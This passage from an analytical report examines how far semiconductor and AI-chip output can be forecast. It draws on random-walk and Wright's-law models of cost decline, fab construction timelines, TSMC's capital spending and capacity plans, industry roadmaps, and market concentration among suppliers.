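For transistors, Farmer and Lafond report a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 over 38 years of data. For DRAM, they report a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38 over 37 years. The transistor drift multiplies the cost by *e*<sup>−0.50</sup>, or 0.61, each year, a fall of 39%. The 38 years of transistor data contain 37 yearly changes, so at a horizon of five years the error term is 5 + 25/37, or 5.68. Multiplying its square root, 2.38, by the volatility of 0.24 gives a standard deviation of 0.57. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 1.12 in logs, which is a factor of about 3.1.

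The table gives the results as the number of times cheaper the product becomes.

| Product and horizon | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, *θ* = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 5 years | 12 | 4.0 to 37 | 2.8 to 53 |
| Transistors, 10 years | 148 | 28 to 790 | 16 to 1,400 |
| DRAM, 5 years | 9.5 | 1.6 to 56 | 0.92 to 98 |
| DRAM, 10 years | 90 | 6.3 to 1,290 | 2.5 to 3,200 |

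These forecasts use nearly four decades of data on two of the steadiest improvements in industrial history. Transistors will almost certainly be cheaper after ten years, but the top of the corrected range is about 90 times the bottom. For DRAM, the five-year range includes a price 8% higher than at the start. A planner can use such a forecast to judge whether transistors will be much cheaper in ten years, but not to estimate their cost to within a factor of two.

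Technologies that improve faster also tend to be harder to forecast precisely. Across the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, volatility rises with the rate of improvement and is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. They knew of no prior reason to expect this, but suggest that investors may be accepting more risk for higher returns, or that rapid progress may amplify fluctuations.

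### How little a short record supports

Suppose two forecasters look five years ahead, one using 40 yearly changes and the other using four. If both know the true volatility, the error term is 5 + 25/40 = 5.625 for the first and 5 + 25/4 = 11.25 for the second. The second forecast therefore has twice the variance, and its range on a log scale is 1.4 times as wide. At ten years the terms are 12.5 and 35, so the gap widens with the horizon.

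In practice nobody knows the true volatility, and four changes are a poor basis for estimating it because they may happen to be similar. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The multiplier is 1.05 for 40 changes and 3 for four. The 95% range must also come from Student's *t* distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve when the sample is small. If both forecasters estimate a volatility of 0.24 and shocks are independent, the five-year range extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the central forecast with 40 changes, and a factor of 13 with four.

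The record for AI chips is short, with only four yearly changes. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since. Treating these changes as steps in a random walk gives an average growth factor of 3.1 a year and a central forecast of about 290-fold growth over five years, with a 95% range from 2.7-fold to about 31,000-fold. Leaving out 2023 would remove nearly all of that width, but the forecaster would have to know that no year will again be so unusual, whether fast or slow.

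Sixteen quarterly changes give a better estimate of volatility than four yearly ones, but they do little to improve the estimate of drift. That estimate still depends on the first value, the last value and the time between them, so only more years of data can reduce the *τ*²/*m* term.

The hindcasts support the claim that longer records help. As Farmer and Lafond raised *m* from 4 to 16, the errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts. The pattern held up to *m* = 35, though only five technologies had enough data at that length. The result is a reason to start from six decades of semiconductor data, as the chip-output argument does. But the formula assumes that the drift stays the same throughout the record. If the drift has changed, including old years can make a forecast worse.

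### Wright's law

Forecasts based on dates extrapolate progress over time, but in 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, proposed that progress depends on production. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. The usual explanation is that workers and engineers learn by making things.

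In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) write the law in the same form as the random walk. Each year's change in log cost equals a constant *ω* times the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. They estimate *ω* at −0.849 for transistors, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 44%. For DRAM, each doubling cuts the cost by 38%.

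Wright's law and Moore's law give almost the same forecast if production grows exponentially. If a factory makes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in successive years, its cumulative output is 1, 3, 7 and 15 units, which comes ever closer to doubling each year. A fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is then nearly the same as a fixed percentage fall per year. Devendra Sahal noted in 1979 that, under exponential growth, Wright's exponent *ω* should equal the drift of cost divided by the growth rate of cumulative production. For transistors, −0.498/0.582 is −0.856, close to the −0.849 that Lafond and colleagues estimated directly.

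The error formulas also match. Under Wright's law, the *τ*²/*m* term becomes the square of total future growth in log cumulative production, divided by the sum of squared past yearly growth. If that growth is always *r*, the term is (*τr*)²/(*mr*²), which simplifies to *τ*²/*m*. Uneven growth would make *ω* easier to estimate, because the data would show how costs respond to faster and slower growth. But cumulative production rarely grows unevenly, because a running total smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output. The unexplained volatility of transistor costs is 0.240 under the calendar model and 0.226 under Wright's law, and for DRAM the figures are 0.383 and 0.380.

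*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier compared six proposed laws across 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the exponential time trend came close behind. Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A law that combined learning with a time trend fitted past data well but produced large and inconsistent errors in years it had not been fitted to, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison.

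The choice between the time trend and Wright's law matters when production stops growing. Suppose transistor output grew at its usual rate and then stayed flat for five years. The time trend would still predict that transistors become 12 times cheaper. Cumulative production would rise only 3.2-fold, so Wright's law would predict that they become 2.7 times cheaper. The choice also matters in a boom, because a surge in chip spending speeds up the fall in costs only if production causes progress. Otherwise, buyers get more chips at prices that would have fallen anyway.

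Lafond and colleagues say the evidence establishes a correlation but not its cause. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so the same curve could appear if falling prices were raising production. The Second World War offers a partial test because military demand did not depend much on price. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer studied US wartime production and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend over time. Aircraft and ships differ greatly from chips, but the result suggests that neither law fully explains falling costs on its own.

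Wright's law predicts cost at a given level of production, so a forecaster who uses it to forecast computing power must first predict production. Lafond and colleagues avoided this problem in their hindcasts by giving the model the true future production figures. A real forecast can't use such figures, and production is what the chip-output argument is meant to predict.

### From cost to output

The chip-output argument depends on a forecast of quantity, which requires forecasting spending as well as unit cost, and the spending forecast has its own errors. If transistors become half as expensive, output doubles if buyers spend the same amount, but stays the same if they spend half as much.

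Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model can also be applied directly to production figures, but they reported that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Their example was nuclear power, for which a forecast made in 1980 from past production would have been far more optimistic than one made in 2015. Nagy and colleagues did find that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every technology they studied, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor.

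Transistor production gives a rough test of the model. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, it grew about 1.8x a year (0.585 in logs), with a volatility of 0.157. Extrapolating from 2002 gives 1,120-fold growth by 2014, about 4.5 times the 250-fold growth implied by industry estimates for those two years. If the shocks are independent, the 95% range is about 330 to 3,800, which excludes the 250-fold estimate. If they are correlated, with *θ* at 0.63, the range widens to about 210 to 5,900 and just includes it.

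Growth in semiconductor output slowed after 2002, which is normal for a technology that is spreading through an economy. Output usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then rapidly, and finally levels off. The early part of an S-curve is nearly impossible to distinguish from an exponential.

The Oxford group has since moved from costs to this problem. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the group's models for performance curves, which track a technology's cost or quality over time, and sets out a research agenda. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) fits S-curves to the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Its central forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead and when the technology had reached only 5% of its final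 level.

That is much better than the random walk's ten-year forecasts of transistor costs. However, all 120 technologies are mature, so the researchers knew each one's final level and could work out when it had reached 5% of it. Nobody knows the final level of AI compute, or whether the world has already passed 5% of it. Wagenvoort and colleagues' forecast for solar power, which is still growing, has a wide range. They give a 90% probability that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, and the upper figure is about 16 times the lower one.

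*Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that S-curves are regularities in past data rather than causes or laws, and that careless use of them makes contested processes look inevitable. A new programme at the group's institute, INET Oxford, will study how AI spreads and performs, so there may eventually be a tested method for predicting the quantity that AI forecasters care about.

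### Breaks in the trend

In the random-walk model, drift and volatility never change. A lasting change in either is a structural break. The end of Dennard scaling and the rising cost of wafers after 28 nm are obvious candidates.

Farmer and Lafond accept that their data contain such breaks, but they reply that their hindcasts ran through every break in the records and that the overall error distribution includes the resulting errors. In their view, breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to invalidate the method. This is a good answer for a forecaster who picks a technology at random from the 53, but it is less reassuring for one who has reason to think that a particular trend has already changed.

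Transistor costs are such a case. The IBS estimates for Apple's phone processors run from the 16 nm node, which Apple first used in 2015, to the 3 nm node, which it first used in 2023. Extrapolating the long-run drift over those eight years gives transistors that are 55 times cheaper, with a 95% range of about 8 to 390 even after the correction for carried-over shocks. IBS's figures show that they became only 2.3 times cheaper, or about three times after inflation. The comparison is imperfect because IBS estimates manufacturing cost for one company's processors, while the Santa Fe data track prices. But the outcome is so far outside the range that a break in the drift is a much better explanation than bad luck.

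The 125% rise in DRAM prices that Gartner forecast for 2026 would be an extreme shock. With a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38, the rise, which is 0.81 in logs, is 3.3 standard deviations above the expected change. Under a normal curve, a rise that large should happen in about one year in 2,000. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme shocks were more frequent than the normal curve allows. However, their test pooled all the technologies, and extreme shocks may well be more frequent than average in a market as prone to shortages and gluts as memory.

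### Which technologies get long records

The hindcasts can only include technologies for which someone kept data. Nagy and colleagues used every technology they could find with at least ten years of cost and production figures and no gaps, so a product that failed after four years could not qualify. Researchers also rarely publish experience curves for technologies that did not improve. Lafond and colleagues took their examples from published studies of experience curves, and they acknowledge that their sample is therefore likely to be strongly biased.

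Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies whose cost did not fall significantly. These include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 0.13 a year in logs. They say they were interested in technologies that improve. But they applied this filter to each complete record, including the years they then hindcast. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in its early years could not have known that it would be excluded.

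There are two partial replies. Nagy and colleagues argue that having many independent datasets makes biases more likely to be random than systematic. This helps with measurement errors but not with a bias that all the datasets share. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times with about half of the technologies removed at random, and the forecast errors grew with the horizon in the same way each time, so no small group of technologies drives their result. But a random subset of a selected sample is still selected, so this test cannot show how technologies missing from the original sample would have behaved.

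The same objection applies to semiconductors. Forecasters use chip output because its record is unusually long and steady, and they might not have chosen it if growth had stopped in 1985. If forecasters choose a series because it was steady in the past, its measured volatility will tend to understate its future volatility. The ranges for transistors and DRAM are therefore better treated as minimum widths.

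## How new chip capacity is planned, paid for and built

A statistical trend leaves out the fabs that chip makers are already building, which forecasters can check directly. The defender's second premise is that the causes of growth are visible years ahead. That premise relies on the long delay between the decision to build a fab and its first output.

### From a demand estimate to full output

The table gives rough times and costs for a $20 billion fab, a typical total for advanced logic in the early 2020s. Equipment usually makes up 70% to 80% of that total.

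| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating demand with customers | Starts two to three years or more before production | Small |
| Board approval | Once a quarter | None yet, but it releases the money |
| Building and cleanroom | One to two years | $4–6 billion |
| Ordering and installing equipment | A year or more, partly during construction | $14–16 billion |
| Ramp to full output | One to two years | Lower profit while output is low |

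TSMC's managers described two estimates of demand in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (January 2026). One adds up customers' product plans, and the other starts from broad market trends. C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, said he had also spent three or four months asking the cloud companies that buy the finished chips whether AI was helping their business, and had checked their finances.

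Adding up customers' forecasts would overstate demand. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed every customer, but that all their truths put together were "not a truth". Suppose three cloud companies each plan to win half of the same market. Any one of them may succeed, but together they would order 50% more chips than the market can use. During a shortage, customers may also order more than they need, hoping to get a larger share. TSMC therefore compares orders with the progress of data centres, and NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* reports that the company sent a team to the United States to inspect construction and power supply.

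TSMC's directors then approve the spending, often well before the company pays for anything. At one meeting in August 2025, they approved about $20.7 billion, half of what the company spent that year.

Construction centres on the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and a floor that damps vibration. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes two to three years to build a new fab and "another one to two years to ramp it up". John VerWey found in *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, just under two years, from the start of construction to production, and 654 days in Taiwan. Those averages include many small and simple fabs, so today's advanced ones plausibly take longer.

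Chip makers order equipment long before the cleanroom is ready, because suppliers build the largest machines to order. Once the cleanroom is ready, engineers connect each machine to power, water and gases, and adjust it until its results match those of an existing production line.

During the ramp, the fab processes more wafers each month and gets more working chips from each one. If defects land on the wafer at random, the share of chips that work is roughly

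*Y* = *e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>

where *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 74% of chips measuring one square centimetre work, but only 9% of chips as large as the H100, which measures 8.14. If engineers reduce defects to 0.1, the shares rise to 90% and 44%. The same wafers then yield five times as many of the large chips. Real yields are higher, since designers include spare processing units to replace faulty ones, but large AI chips still gain far more from the ramp than small phone chips do.

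TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how long the steps can take together. The company announced it in December 2022 and expected production in 2026, but in January 2024 it postponed the start to 2027 or 2028. It later sped up the project because of demand for AI chips. TSMC reported that construction was complete by January 2026. The equipment was due to arrive in the second half of 2026, according to *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (Lee, 2026). Volume production should begin in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). If the ramp takes one to two years, the fab will reach full output in 2028 or 2029, about six or seven years after the announcement.

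A new process node takes about as long even without such delays. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop A14, the node after N2, build capacity for it and ramp up production.

### What a forecaster can read off today

TSMC said in January that its planned spending for 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027, with most of the new capacity coming in 2028 and 2029. By late 2026, a forecaster can therefore treat the number of advanced fabs producing in 2027 as nearly settled.

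The output of those fabs is slightly more flexible. TSMC is converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers, and it moves some work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines. These measures help customers who need N3, but much of the gain comes from reducing output at older nodes. Wei also said the company's own use of AI could make its fabs 1% or 2% more productive.

N3 has the clearest schedule of any node. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target, but made an exception for N3 in April 2026 because of demand for AI. TSMC has published a list of fabs and dates for N3, which NOWnews updated in October, but no growth rate.

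| N3 fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| First additional fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second additional fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC announced the first additional Tainan fab only about a year before it was due to start production. A fab takes two to three years to build, so work on the site, or on a building that TSMC could reuse, had probably begun well before the announcement. Forecasters who count only announced fabs can therefore miss capacity that is less than two years away.

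New capacity is hard to forecast beyond 2028 or 2029. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, but Wei gave no firm schedule and said the pace would depend on the market. 张 reports that in October the company said it was too early to give a spending figure for any year after 2026. Wei expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether it would dip before then.

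Fabs under construction are a better guide to the maximum capacity that could be added than to the minimum. A fab can't make chips until it is built, but its owner can slow construction or leave the finished cleanroom empty. In January 2022, Intel announced two fabs in Ohio and expected production to begin in 2025. In February 2025, it delayed the first one to 2030 or 2031. A forecast that counted the Ohio site as 2025 capacity would have been wrong by at least five years, even though construction was under way.

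### The rising price of a fab

Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped found Intel, holds that the cost of a new fab doubles about every four years. Costs have risen more slowly than that in recent decades. An advanced fab cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and at Rock's rate one would have cost more than $100 billion by 2022. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2017 that a 3 nm fab would cost more than $20 billion, which implies a doubling about every six years.

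These figures are for fabs of different sizes, so a better measure for forecasting is the investment needed to process another 1,000 wafers a month. When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned to spend about $12 billion on capacity for 20,000 wafers a month, or $600 million per thousand. TSMC said the same capacity costs substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost more again for A14. Chip makers therefore have to spend more with each new node to add wafer capacity at the same rate.

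Capital intensity, or capex as a share of sales, indicates how long a company can keep increasing its capex. A company that spends 35% of its sales on fabs can double its capex without strain if sales also double. If sales stay flat, doubling capex raises the share to 70%, and the company would probably have to borrow, cut research or stop paying dividends.

### Why chip makers build less than peak demand

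Most of a fab's costs continue even when it has no orders. In a hypothetical fab, fixed costs, mainly for the building and equipment, are $8,000 a year for each wafer of annual capacity. Each wafer sells for $20,000 and uses $4,000 of materials and power, leaving $16,000 towards fixed costs and profit. The fab makes a profit of $8,000 per wafer when full and breaks even when half full.

Suppose the owner can add capacity for one more wafer. The owner pays the $8,000 whatever happens, but receives the $16,000 only if demand is high enough to use the extra capacity. The investment is worthwhile only if the chance of such high demand exceeds 8,000/16,000, or 50%. An owner who follows this rule will build a fab that falls short of demand about half the time. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many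 people will want one.

The rule favours building more when prices are higher. If the wafer sold for $36,000, the required chance would fall to 25%. Memory makers earned windfalls from higher prices in 2026, but TSMC rejected fourfold or fivefold price increases because its customers would not survive them. This protects its customers' business, but TSMC then earns less during shortages to cover the cost of idle fabs in other years, so it has less reason to build for the highest possible demand.

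Competition pushes TSMC to build more capacity, since customers who cannot get enough wafers may turn to Samsung or Intel. But customers cannot switch quickly, because preparing a design for another company's process takes years. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

### TSMC's spending and AI demand

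TSMC's capital spending has followed the whole chip market more closely than it has followed the AI chip market. The 2026 row uses the company's budget and its October sales forecast.

| Year | Capex | Sales | Capex as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30.0 billion | $56.8 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | $75.9 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | $69.3 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90.1 billion | 33% |
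| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | 34–36% |

TSMC's capital spending fell by 18% between 2022 and 2024, while demand for AI chips rose sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023. TSMC cut spending because phone and computer makers, which were then much larger customers than AI chip designers, were ordering less after the pandemic boom. Even in 2025, AI accelerators made up only a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue.

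With a delay of two to three years, money that TSMC held back in 2023 and 2024 would have become capacity between 2025 and 2027, which fits the timing of the shortage that followed. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that the company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. A forecaster who extrapolated AI demand from 2023 would have seen no sign of that demand in TSMC's capex for nearly two years.

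Spending has since risen quickly. TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. In October it left the budget unchanged but raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44%, from close to 30% in January, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The revision added billions of dollars to expected sales within nine months, far too short a time for new fabs to contribute.

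TSMC's budget for the year is a forecast of what it will spend. It spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $13.84 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach its target, it has to spend between $19.4 billion and $23.4 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than in the third.

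张 reports that analysts expect TSMC's capex to reach between $75 billion and $90 billion in 2027, which would be 1.2 to 1.45 times the midpoint of the 2026 range. In April, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he expected sales to keep growing faster than capex. Capex has stayed near 34% of sales since 2024, so its recent increase has depended on sales growth. If AI customers stopped raising their orders, TSMC would probably stop raising its capex soon afterwards, and the effect on output would appear two or three years later.

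### Announced growth in capacity

According to 박, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Capacity at its newest nodes and packaging lines is growing much faster. Lee reports a company forecast that combined capacity for N2 and A16, a variant of N2, will grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, or 2.9-fold in total. Lee also reports a company forecast that CoWoS packaging capacity will grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total.

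The N2 figure partly reflects a small starting point. TSMC began volume production of N2 only in late 2025, and the node supplied 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Any successful node grows quickly in its first years, while older ones stop growing or shrink as TSMC converts their equipment. The growth rate of N2 and A16 is therefore a poor guide to future growth in total advanced logic output.

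Capacity growth also may not be steady. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) quotes Wei's October forecast that N2 capacity will more than double in 2027. If that forecast and the earlier one both hold for the whole N2 family, capacity can grow by no more than about 45% in 2028. Extending 2027's growth rate into 2028 would give a figure well above TSMC's plan.

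Lee reports that TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 82% a year, which is nearly the same as the growth rate for CoWoS packaging. Packaging lines also cost less than fabs. TSMC is spending 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget on packaging, testing and mask making together, and 70% to 80% on advanced nodes.

Reports differ on how many projects TSMC has under way. 张 gives nearly 25, while Focus Taiwan and NOWnews give nearly 20. The lower figure is more likely, because 张 and NOWnews both describe plans for 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, a total of 18 or 19. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* compares about 20 projects with the usual four or five at once, but names no source for the comparison. If the comparison is right, TSMC is trying to build four to five times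 its usual number of plants at once, and they may take longer to build than past plants did.

### Roadmaps as self-fulfilling plans

For about two decades, the industry also published a schedule that extended well beyond the time needed to build a factory. American companies wrote the first national roadmap in 1992. Groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined them to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which set targets up to 15 years ahead. Its tables used colours to distinguish targets that manufacturers already knew how to reach from those with no known solution.

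Some scholars and engineers, including the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines* (1996), concluded that Moore's law had become partly self-fulfilling. Moore himself described it in similar terms. A new node requires printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, masks and test equipment to be ready at about the same time. Each supplier has to start its research years earlier, and will lose money if the others are late. A shared date reduces that risk. Chip makers also learn from it how fast their rivals intend to move, so none dares to plan for a slower pace.

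In the 1990s, the semiconductor industry moved faster than its shared roadmap. The 1994 roadmap scheduled the 180 nm node for 2001, but manufacturers reached it in 1999. This suggests that competition mattered at least as much to progress as the shared schedule, since companies moved ahead of the schedule as soon as they could.

EUV lithography arrived more than a decade late. Intel and other companies formed a consortium to develop it in 1997 and expected to use it in production in the mid-2000s. The light source remained too weak to process wafers at a profitable speed, and chip makers did not adopt EUV in volume until about 2019. In the meantime they kept increasing density with older machines and multiple exposures, which made wafers much more expensive after 28 nm and slowed the fall in cost per transistor.

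In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for pilot production on 450 mm wafers in 2012. Such a wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so fabs could have processed more silicon with each step. But equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine for a handful of customers, who would have received most of the savings. Chiang Shang-yi, who had led TSMC's research, later told the Computer History Museum that TSMC also came to see the change as an advantage for its larger rivals. Although engineers had a plausible design, the industry dropped the project in the mid-2010s because too few companies had a reason to pay for it.

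Intel planned its 10 nm node for about 2016 and aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as on its 14 nm node, without using EUV lithography. Yields stayed low, and Intel did not ship large volumes until 2019. TSMC began volume production of N7, a node with similar density, in 2018. The industry stayed near its trend despite Intel's failure because another manufacturer was ready. That protection is weaker now that so few companies compete at the newest nodes.

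These cases support a limited version of the self-fulfilling argument. A shared plan can coordinate many companies' investments when a workable technology exists and each company expects to profit. It cannot solve technical problems, such as a light source that is too dim, or give suppliers a reason to pay for something that mainly benefits others.

The ITRS ended in 2016. By then, only a few companies still made the most advanced chips, and they preferred to plan privately with their suppliers. The engineers' association IEEE continued the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which covers complete systems as well as chips. The IRDS still helps researchers identify technical problems, but forecasters can no longer treat the roadmap's dates as the common plan of a large industry.

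### More research for the same progress

Even when chip makers kept to the trend, they had to employ more and more researchers to do so. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the increase in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the research spending of chip and equipment companies by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. They then used a simple identity:

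growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a roughly constant growth rate, while the number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, must therefore have fallen to one eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of nearly 7% a year.

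The estimate is rough because company research budgets also pay for faster circuits, lower power use and products unrelated to transistor counts, and rival companies often solve the same problem separately. If such work took up a growing share of the budgets, Bloom and colleagues' figures overstate the decline. They found a large fall with each of several definitions of relevant research, so the direction is much more certain than the factor of 18.

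Their result means that transistor counts kept growing at a steady exponential rate only because companies kept increasing their research effort, so the long record is not evidence that growth would continue at that rate without further increases. Over the 43 years, research productivity fell by about 13% with each doubling in transistor count. If that relationship continued and the number of researchers stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to about 3.3 years after a decade. Transistor counts would rise about 14-fold in those ten years, compared with 32-fold if research kept expanding at its old pace.

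TSMC's published plans imply even slower growth in density. TSMC expects its A14 process to be close to 20% denser than N2 and to enter volume production in 2028, two to three years after N2. That is growth of 6% to 9% a year, compared with 29% a year between Intel's 4004 and Nvidia's H100.

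## Dependence on a few suppliers

TSMC's construction plans are useful to forecasters because the company makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. A few companies also dominate other stages of AI chip production. Forecasters therefore have fewer plans to follow, but a mistake or accident at one company can make a forecast of world output wrong.

### Market shares

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The market has become more concentrated during the AI boom. TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

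TSMC's share of advanced logic is usually estimated at about 90%, and company revenues support that figure. Market Business News reports that TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from 7 nm and newer nodes in the third quarter. At that rate, its second-quarter sales of $40.2 billion included about $32 billion from those nodes. Even if all of the $3.26 billion that Samsung's foundry earned came from 7 nm and newer nodes, TSMC would have about 91% of the two companies' combined total. The calculation leaves out SMIC, as well as Intel, which makes advanced processors mainly for its own products.

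Capacity is less concentrated than revenue. Boston Consulting Group and the SIA estimated in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2022 and South Korea had 31%. TSMC charges more per wafer than Samsung and has run its fabs closer to full capacity, so its share of revenue exceeds its share of capacity.

Three companies make nearly all HBM. The research firm Counterpoint put SK Hynix at 57% of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung at 22% and Micron at 21%. Samsung has probably gained since then, because TrendForce reports growing orders in 2026 for the base dies that Samsung's foundry makes for HBM. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines.

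### Why rivals catch up slowly

Competing with an established foundry takes manufacturing experience as well as money and construction time. A foundry raises its yield by processing many wafers and tracing the defects, so the company with the most customers learns fastest. A rival with poor yields struggles to win the large orders that would help it improve.

Samsung and Intel had chips from 2 nm processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The early start brought Samsung little business, and improving its 2 nm yield is still its major target, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, accounted for 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter. That share was worth up to $3.7 billion, roughly what Samsung's entire foundry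 business had earned in the second quarter.

Intel can make advanced chips in volume, but it has few outside customers and is missing from TrendForce's top ten foundries, where the tenth-place company earned $432 million. Intel is ahead of TSMC in using High-NA EUV, a newer type of machine that prints finer patterns. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says Intel has exposed more than a million wafers on these machines and plans to use them for its 14A process in 2028. TSMC plans to adopt them in 2030 or 2031.

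SMIC's revenue rose 20% in one quarter, to just over $3 billion, and the company may soon overtake Samsung. But TrendForce attributes the growth to PC chips, supporting chips for AI servers, and flash memory, so the increase is weak evidence of progress in advanced logic. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it makes its 7 nm chips with multiple exposures on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which lowers yield and raises costs.

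Even an experienced manufacturer can take a long time to qualify as a supplier of AI parts. Samsung, then the world's largest memory maker, announced a 12-layer version of its HBM3E memory in February 2024, but Korean newspapers reported that the memory didn't pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025.

### Fewer plans to follow, larger errors

A forecaster can learn a lot from a few companies' financial reports. TSMC publishes its capital spending and its revenue by process node every quarter. ASML publishes its equipment sales by country, which show where capacity will appear later. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan took 32% of those sales, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML already has orders for delivery in 2028.

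However, TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on outside estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. Capacity could therefore have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 in 2024, and rivals' figures cannot narrow that range.

When production is concentrated in a few suppliers, forecast errors no longer average out across them. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance each year of an accident that halves its output for that year. The table compares one supplier with ten equal suppliers whose accidents are independent.

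| | One supplier | Ten suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of total output per year | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of at least one accident in a year | 5% | 40% |
| Total output lost in one accident | 50% | 5% |
| Standard deviation of total output | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Chance of ten years without an accident | 60% | 0.6% |

The average loss is the same, but with one supplier the losses come rarely and all at once. The last row matters most to forecasters who rely on past data. With ten suppliers, a ten-year record will almost certainly include some accidents, so they can measure how often accidents happen. With one supplier, the record will probably include none, so the trend will look steadier than it is.

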